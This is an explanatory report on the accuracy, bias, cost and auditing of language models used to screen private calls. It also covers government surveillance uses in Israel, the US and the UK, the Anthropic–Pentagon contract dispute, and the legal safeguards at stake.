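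Results on crime and extremism are weaker. *PRISON* (2025) tested eight models on recognising behaviour such as false statements, manipulation and framing someone else. They were right 46% of the time, and GPT-4o did best at 54%. All eight models are now old. *Beyond the pale* (2026) looked for extremist documents in the text used to train language models and found about one in every 2,000 documents. The researchers had difficulty rechecking documents that their first filter rejected, so their count is a lower bound and the filter's recall is unknown.

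Some studies report better figures for a different measure, such as agreement with experts. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models agreed with expert labels on 87% to 93% of judgements about humanitarian transcripts. That level of agreement is useful for sorting interviews by topic, but it is weak evidence that a model can find rare calls, because a system can agree with experts on almost every item and still miss all the relevant ones.

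### Unchecked misses and new code words

A published recall can be much too high if it doesn't account for unflagged items that nobody checked. Carpenter's team also searched for "lean", which can mean a drink containing codeine. Among the posts a person labelled, GPT-4, an older model, found 199 of the 236 relevant ones, a recall of 84%. But the labeller had checked every post GPT-4 flagged and only about 1,300 of the 58,000 it called unrelated. Seven of those 1,300 were about opioids.

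If the unchecked posts were similar to the sample, they contained about 310 more misses, and GPT-4's recall would be about 36%. With only seven misses in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be from 23% to 55%. This doesn't affect the "smack" results, because a person labelled all of those posts.

Carpenter and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise unfamiliar code words, like the smugglers' "wedding". They took 80 posts about opioids and 80 about other things and replaced the slang with the names of Pokémon characters. On average, the four models still found 59% of the opioid posts, and 98% of the posts they flagged were relevant. The one word list that had recognised the original slang found 10%. This is an advantage over keywords, but the rest of a post often revealed its subject. Smugglers who disguised the whole conversation, by also mentioning a cake, a church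 and a guest list, would leave fewer clues. The researchers oppose using such models to profile or prosecute individuals, partly because what people post may be untrue.

### Dialect, language and identity

Language models can treat speakers of different dialects unequally even when the transcript is perfect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models tended to continue text in African American English as if it were standard English. The tendency was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The study did not test screening, but a screening model that misread such a phrase could take a denial to mean its opposite. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) gave ten models statements with the same meaning in different varieties of English. The models associated African American and Nigerian vernacular speech with more negative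 descriptions of a person as a tenant or neighbour.

The closest test to call screening used simulated emergency calls to the police. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each transcript one of five priority levels. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as whether the caller described a suspect as wearing Islamic dress. These details shifted the priority by an average of 0.207 levels in ambiguous calls, but only 0.015 levels when violence was in progress.

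The shifts went in both directions. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag in a subway, but lowered it when he was loitering near a monument. In English, a call about a man following someone home also got lower priority when he was described as Black. Gender had about twice as much effect in Mandarin as in English, while race had about half as much. An agency can't assume that a model it has tested in English will treat people the same way in another language. Ambiguous calls are also the most likely to score near a threshold, where a small shift can decide whether a person listens to the call.

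### Scores and repeated runs

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often conversations are relevant, so that, for example, 80% of the conversations it scores at 80% are relevant. Calibration on one collection of calls doesn't carry over to another with a different base rate. If a score of 80% is correct when half the calls are relevant, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.4% when one call in 1,000 is relevant.

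Agencies also need scores that let them choose a threshold. *SESR-Eval* (2025) had models from that year rate how well research papers fitted a review. From the most lenient threshold to the strictest, recall fell from 100% to 23% and precision rose from 12% to 50%. The researchers wanted recall of at least 95% and precision of about 50%, but no threshold achieved both. The legal product gave Cormack and Grossman only two usable thresholds and no principled way to choose between them.

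The same model can also give different verdicts on identical input. Developers can reduce random variation in a model's output by setting its "temperature" to zero, but small differences in how shared servers process requests can still change the result. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the test. For one model, the rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

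*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) helps explain this pattern. Variation between runs had almost no effect on probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Overall accuracy can still stay nearly constant, as it did over five runs in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025). A screening system could flag Rosa's call on Monday and another borderline call instead on Tuesday, with the same precision and recall on both days. The difference would matter a lot to Rosa, who could hardly challenge a verdict that the agency itself cannot reproduce.

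### Invented details in summaries

Speech recognisers sometimes write words that nobody spoke, and a language model can invent more when it describes the transcript. The nearest evidence comes from questions about collections of documents, not summaries of long calls. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found invented or unsupported material in 12 of 40 answers. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT, 40% for Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google product that cites passages from the documents. These rates are very rough because each product gave only 10 to 15 answers, and newer versions may do better.

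An error in a summary can be worse than a wrong flag, because a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt a detail that fits the rest. Attaching a timestamp to every statement would let the reviewer play that part of the recording. This would expose an invented threat, but not a joke or denial that the summary left out.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An agency might try to reduce false positives by having a second model check the first one's flags. Lu and colleagues did this by running the same model twice, giving the second pass the first one's reasoning and instructions to be more conservative. False positives fell from 156 to 109. A second filter with the same false-positive rate and independent errors would have left about three of the 156.

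Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' false-positive rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones if the rates are equal. With two rates of 1% and a correlation of 0.3:

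P(both wrong) = 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0031

In the earlier example of 10 million calls, the second filter would leave 1,000 false positives if the two filters' errors were independent, and about 31,000 if they had a correlation of 0.3. That correlation is realistic for the true-or-false claims that Gorbett's team tested on 15 models. Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation. With one method, it fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors did not fall.

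Combining several models' votes improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by a standard formula their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time.

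Other tests also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. More accurate models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors. Confidence does not reliably reveal a shared error either. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

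These tests used questions that the models often got wrong, and the correlation could differ for rare false positives on phone calls. An agency would have to measure the correlation on its own recordings.

### The cost of reading a million calls

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A ten-minute call contains about 2,000 tokens, so a million such calls contain about 2 billion. If a developer charges p dollars per million tokens of input, processing all the calls costs about 2,000 × p dollars.

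Prices vary widely between models, and some vendors do not disclose them. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what its product would cost beyond the basic allowance. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading the calls would cost $2,000, and at $10 it would cost $20,000. Long instructions, written explanations and a second model would add to the cost. Each new question that requires rereading the calls would cost about as much again.

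People would need about 167,000 hours to listen to a million ten-minute calls. That is 93 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year, or $5 million at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. The model is therefore hundreds or thousands of times cheaper, before counting the cost of transcribing the calls and reviewing its flags.

That review could easily cost more than the model. With a false-positive rate of 1%, staff would have to listen to about 10,000 irrelevant calls, which would take 1,667 hours and cost $50,000. At the legal product's rate of about 17%, the review would cost roughly $850,000. An agency would probably save money with a model that makes fewer false positives, even if it costs ten times as much per token.

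### A test that an agency could publish

An agency could test its own system and publish the results without revealing any conversation. It would draw calls at random from an ordinary month, so that relevant calls are as rare as in actual use, and it would fix the model, instructions and threshold before the test. Lu and colleagues refined their instructions on the same messages they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make results look better than they would on new messages.

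Two people would then judge each sampled call without knowing whether the machine had flagged it, and a third would settle disagreements. They should listen to the recording rather than read the transcript, because a transcription error could mislead both them and the model. They would also need detailed written rules. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, a detailed codebook raised six models' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.68–0.81 to 0.84–0.91. The same person wrote the codebook and the labels, so these figures partly measure how well the models learned one person's view.

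Listeners will still disagree about some calls. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another on 93% of texts where models agreed, but on only 60% of those where models disagreed. The agency should therefore publish how often its listeners disagreed, and recalculate precision and recall without the disputed calls.

As in any audit of misses, the sample must include unflagged calls. A method from research on police radio might seem to make this cheaper. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, counted keywords in machine transcripts of Baltimore police radio, where even the best recogniser had a word error rate of 48%. They then used a smaller set of human transcripts to correct the counts:

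corrected average = machine average on the large set − average of (machine count − human count) on the small set

The share of police keywords with statistically reliable estimates rose to 56%, from 43% with machine transcripts alone and 27% with human transcripts alone.

This correction works best when the machine makes few mistakes compared with the number of items it is counting. If a screening system's precision is below 50%, its mistakes outnumber the relevant calls, and the simple correction makes the estimate less certain than human labels alone. An agency with such a system would do better to sample flagged and unflagged calls separately and weight each group by its size.

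Each language and major dialect also needs a large enough sample. If 2% of the calls are in Tigrinya, a random sample of 50,000 contains only about 1,000 of them. If one in 1,000 is relevant, the agency should expect only one relevant Tigrinya call, which is too few to estimate recall. It would have to sample more heavily from less common languages and correct for this in the overall figures. It could also use Guey's method of changing one detail in otherwise identical calls, and run the model several times to count how many verdicts change.

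The published results would consist of the number of calls screened, flagged, sampled and found relevant in each group, with ranges for precision and recall. Labelling would be the main expense. If two people each listened to 50,000 ten-minute calls, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours in total and cost $500,000 at $30 an hour. A smaller sample would cost less but give wider ranges.

An agency could object that publishing results for each language would tell its targets which language to use. This is a reasonable concern for languages in which the system finds almost nothing. The agency could delay publishing those results or combine several languages, and give its inspectors the full figures. The objection is much weaker for a jail or a phone company, because callers can't easily switch to a language the other person doesn't speak.

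## Government use of language models on private communications

Public evidence that a government runs language models on private conversations is strongest for Israel. American and British officials have confirmed that they use AI in intelligence work, but have not said which intercepted communications they apply it to. In the table, "confirmed" means a government, a named official or a company involved has acknowledged the use. "Reported" means the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and "inferred" means the evidence is indirect.

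| Country | Use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Training a large language model on intelligence data in Arabic | Confirmed |
| Israel | Including millions of Palestinians' conversations in that data | Reported |
| Israel | Transcribing, translating and sorting intercepts with smaller models | Reported |
| Israel | Storing millions of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers | Reported, with partial support from Microsoft's records |
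| United States | Running commercial language models on the Pentagon's classified networks | Confirmed |
| United States | Running language models on Section 702 communications | Inferred |
| United Kingdom | Using AI to summarise material and find key information | Confirmed |
| United Kingdom | Using AI to analyse sentiment and map relationships | Inferred |

### Unit 8200's model

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's counterpart to the NSA. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the army set up a team to find military uses for the technology. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install the model on an offline system. The models then available also handled only standard Arabic, not the dialects people speak on the phone. The unit therefore began building its own model, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance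 of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew site Local Call.

An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, described the project in a public lecture in Tel Aviv and presented himself as its lead. He said the aim was to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". Three unnamed security sources confirmed the model's existence. One said it was trained on 100 billion words, though only part of the text came from surveillance.

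A security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they are waiting outside the school. Such a call has no intelligence value, but the source called it "gold" for training. An agency has little reason to keep irrelevant calls for ordinary screening, but training its own model gives it a reason to keep all of them.

The model was still in training in late 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has used it since. Smaller models were already transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and sorting them. Two sources said these helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Far more people are angry than are planning an attack, so a system that flags both could have high precision and still mostly flag people who pose no danger.

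Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the translations and choose suspects for arrest. One source said some commanders simply wanted 100 arrests a month in their area. The army can hold Palestinians for renewable six-month periods without charge or trial, so an arrest may never lead to a hearing that tests the translation or the model's judgement. The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but said that any use of such tools goes through "a rigorous process led by professionals".

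Lavender, an Israeli system that scored how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, shows how serious a wrong flag can be. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises reports that Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people and that its inputs included intercepted calls. +972 Magazine reported that the army knew of an error rate of 10%. If that was the share of flagged people who were not militants, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly flagged. One source said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target. The army disputes this account and says such systems help analysts but do not replace their decisions.

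### Stored calls and Microsoft's withdrawal

Unit 8200 could once store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. It began storing the calls of millions on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which drew on leaked documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour", or 24 million a day. At that volume, a machine with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 240,000 irrelevant calls a day.

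The documents suggest that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unknown how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. At the speed of a fast English speech recogniser, one graphics processor would take about 23 years to transcribe that much audio, and 1,000 processors would take just over a week.

Several sources said the stored calls had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Three said the unit had also used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good enough reason, it searched the calls for one. With enough recordings, staff can find something that sounds incriminating about almost anyone.

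In May 2025, Microsoft said reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It opened another review after the report on the stored calls appeared that August. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence that the ministry used Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands. That finding is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

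Microsoft examined only its own business records, never the recordings, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the final findings were the same. The company's evidence therefore supports the claims about storage and AI services, but the claim that the data consisted of Palestinians' calls still depends on the sources and leaked documents. The Guardian later reported that the data seemed to have left the Netherlands and that the unit had planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

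### American, British and Chinese agencies

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The agreements don't show that anyone uses the models on intercepted conversations, because classified networks also carry plans, logistics and ordinary paperwork.

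The surveillance court's rulings are a more specific clue. The court approved NSA rules for automated processing in 2023 and, a year later, a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that these tools resemble search engines built on language models. This is plausible, but the technical descriptions are secret, and older software can also label and index messages. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a New Yorker report suggesting that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was willing to let the government use them on Section 702 data. Even if it was, that doesn't show the government used them this way.

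In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and to find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International concludes from such statements, leaks and procurement requests that intelligence agencies can probably also use AI to analyse sentiment and map relationships. The organisation also found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules that apply to other users of AI.

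Evidence about China mostly concerns public posts. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts whose users described a tool for monitoring social media discussion of protests and claimed it sent reports to Chinese security services. Their descriptions suggest what suppliers were offering but do not show how Chinese agencies screen private calls.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

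Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

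The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that further restrictions were unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon and Anthropic may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". According to a New York Times report that Scott cites, the Pentagon wanted to use the models on "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", such as their movements and web browsing. The government does not count buying such data as surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that AI could assemble these scattered records "into a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

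A defender of the Pentagon could reply that Congress and the courts should decide which surveillance is acceptable, and that an army cannot plan around a supplier's interpretation of a vague term. The argument is serious, particularly if the supplier could withdraw its software during an operation. It is weaker for uses Congress has never considered, because the lack of a ban is then weak evidence of what legislators would accept.

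Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on August 27, calling one supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". Her order permanently blocks the wider measures, which told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the department remains free to do so.

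On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. It held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that having Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Both cases concerned the Pentagon's power over a supplier, so they did not settle which uses of AI for surveillance are lawful.

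OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon by early March and was among the eight companies in May. Its contract prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and bars the AI from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that these terms rule out deliberate tracking with purchased data, which seems to cover at least part of Anthropic's objection. In Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, former government officials urged Congress to ask what "unconstrained" and "intentionally" mean.

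Agencies describe their collection of Americans' conversations under Section 702 as incidental, so an official could argue that a model screening those intercepted calls was neither unconstrained nor intentionally used for domestic surveillance. Amodei also said that Anthropic supported the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". Neither company's terms would therefore clearly prevent a model from reading an American's conversation with a foreign target.

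### Retention, masking and search logs

In July 2026, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argued in Just Security that language models weaken three safeguards that protect Americans when agencies collect their communications without a warrant. Her article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, covers Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, which allows bulk collection abroad. The NSA programme SOMALGET, for example, recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

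The first safeguard is a limit on retention. Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years, but they can keep it longer if a senior official decides in writing that it serves an authorised intelligence purpose. A model could draft such justifications much faster than staff. Patel also expects analysts to mark more material as potentially useful, hoping a model will find connections in it that a person would miss.

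An official would still have to approve each justification. At one minute each, reading 100,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year. The safeguard would fail if officials approved them in batches without reading them, though an auditor could detect this from the number and timing of the approvals. Machine labels have already accidentally kept a deletion rule from working, as with the FBI's "empty" emails. But a model could also help staff delete Americans' irrelevant calls by finding them sooner. The effect on retention depends on which task the agency gives the model.

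If an agency trained a model on intercepted calls, as Unit 8200 reportedly did, deleting a recording after five years would not remove what the model had learned from it. Patel does not discuss this problem.

Masking protects Americans who appear in intelligence reports. The agency replaces a name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must file a request, which the agency records. Patel argues that a model could work out the name from the other details, so there would be no request to record. In her earlier article, she cites studies in which models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in anonymized interviews.

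These studies make the risk credible, but they used public material, and intelligence reports may contain fewer useful details. A knowledgeable reader can sometimes guess a masked name too. An agency knows the real names, so it could measure the risk directly by giving a model 1,000 old masked reports and counting how many people the model named correctly, named wrongly or left unnamed. The wrong names matter as much as the right ones, because if an analyst quietly accepts a wrong guess, the originating agency never gets a request that would let it correct the mistake.

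Patel's third argument concerns searches under Section 702, where the special rules for looking up an American apply when someone enters a search term such as that person's name or email address. An analyst could instead ask a model who is organising a protest, and the model could identify an American whose name nobody had typed and whose messages never contained the word "protest".

Some existing rules might still apply when a government uses language models on private communications. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that the NSA's 2023 rules let machines label and organise raw communications without a query, but not show them to a person or act on them. Before a machine does either, the surveillance court expects an analyst to record a justification. The query must also have a foreign intelligence purpose and not be too broad. The purpose requirement alone would probably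 rule out a query about who is organising a protest.

A narrower question might be allowed, such as which of a foreign target's contacts could help the target obtain a laboratory permit. The answer might be an American. The general rules would apply to that question, but the stricter rules for Americans and the published count might not, because nobody had searched for an American. Patel is therefore right about the gap in the rules for Americans, but the gap is not unique to language models, since the FBI's participants filter raised much the same problem. A complete record is also possible when analysts use a model, because software can store every prompt, every result and every document that an analyst opens.

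*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends the court's approach, arguing that information inside a machine intrudes on nobody's privacy until a person can observe it or its effects. The court's example of such an effect was a program that adds an American to a no-fly list. The article concludes that current AI probably cannot lawfully run queries by itself, because an analyst must be able to justify each query before seeing the data. Orin Kerr, a law professor who also ties privacy intrusions to human observation, leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because explaining how such systems reach their results is so hard.

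The court's protection also applies only to surveillance under Section 702. Under Executive Order 12333, no court approves the rules, and the FBI needs only a "valid purpose" to search for an American. Patel considers her objections strongest there, and the court's definition of a query does not address them.

*Claude and the Constitution*, written by former officials, describes Section 702 as historically indispensable but calls for Congress to ask whether the surveillance court has received a full description of every AI system in the programme. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told +972 Magazine that a language model might detect threats that people would miss but also draw false connections with serious consequences.

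### Proposed rules and the failures they would address

The proposed Government Surveillance Reform Act, which the Brennan Center and EPIC support, would require a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans. This would address searches like the FBI analyst's check of 19,000 political donors, since no judge would have found probable cause for most of them. But an analyst cannot request a warrant for someone a model has yet to find. To cover language models, the rule would have to apply when the system is about to display an American's communications, even if no one had searched for that person by name. The system could notify the analyst that it had found a relevant conversation and withhold its contents until a judge approved access.

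Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how their models perform. The documented problem is missing information, such as how many calls Suffolk County's software flagged. The law would have to require agencies to publish precision and recall for each major language, not just an overall "accuracy" figure.

Independent testing would address failures like the NSA's false description of its alert list, which the surveillance court had no means of checking. Patel warns that AI companies may refuse to share training data and model weights even with the government. Testers would then find it harder to explain a model's mistakes, but they could still count them by comparing its output with human judgments of the same recordings. They could test whether the model recognises a threat in a call, but not whether the speaker would have carried it out.

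The United States has moved away from such requirements. In June 2026, the Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not specify how. A policy with specific safeguards was due in September.

**Logging by result.** Agencies could record how many Americans appear in the conversations a search returns. This would address the gap left by the FBI's filter, which let agents open an American's messages without a recorded search. If an analyst's prompt contains no names and returns 40 conversations involving 12 Americans, a count of search terms about Americans would record none, while a count of results would record 12. However, agencies often do not know a speaker's nationality, and the NSA presumes that a potential target is foreign if it cannot find out. Investigating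 everyone in the results to complete the count would intrude further on their privacy. Auditors could instead check a random sample of results and estimate the total.

Supplier contracts can restrict a use that the law allows. Microsoft eventually enforced its terms by withdrawing some services from Unit 8200, but only after journalists had published what the company could not see for itself, and the unit was reportedly ready to move its data to a competitor. OpenAI refused to work directly with the unit, but the Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's model through Microsoft. The Pentagon had eight other suppliers within months of rejecting Anthropic's terms.

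Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and it has given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. Employees may notice warning signs that do not appear in business records, but they are much less likely to do so on a classified network, where the customer controls who can see the prompts.
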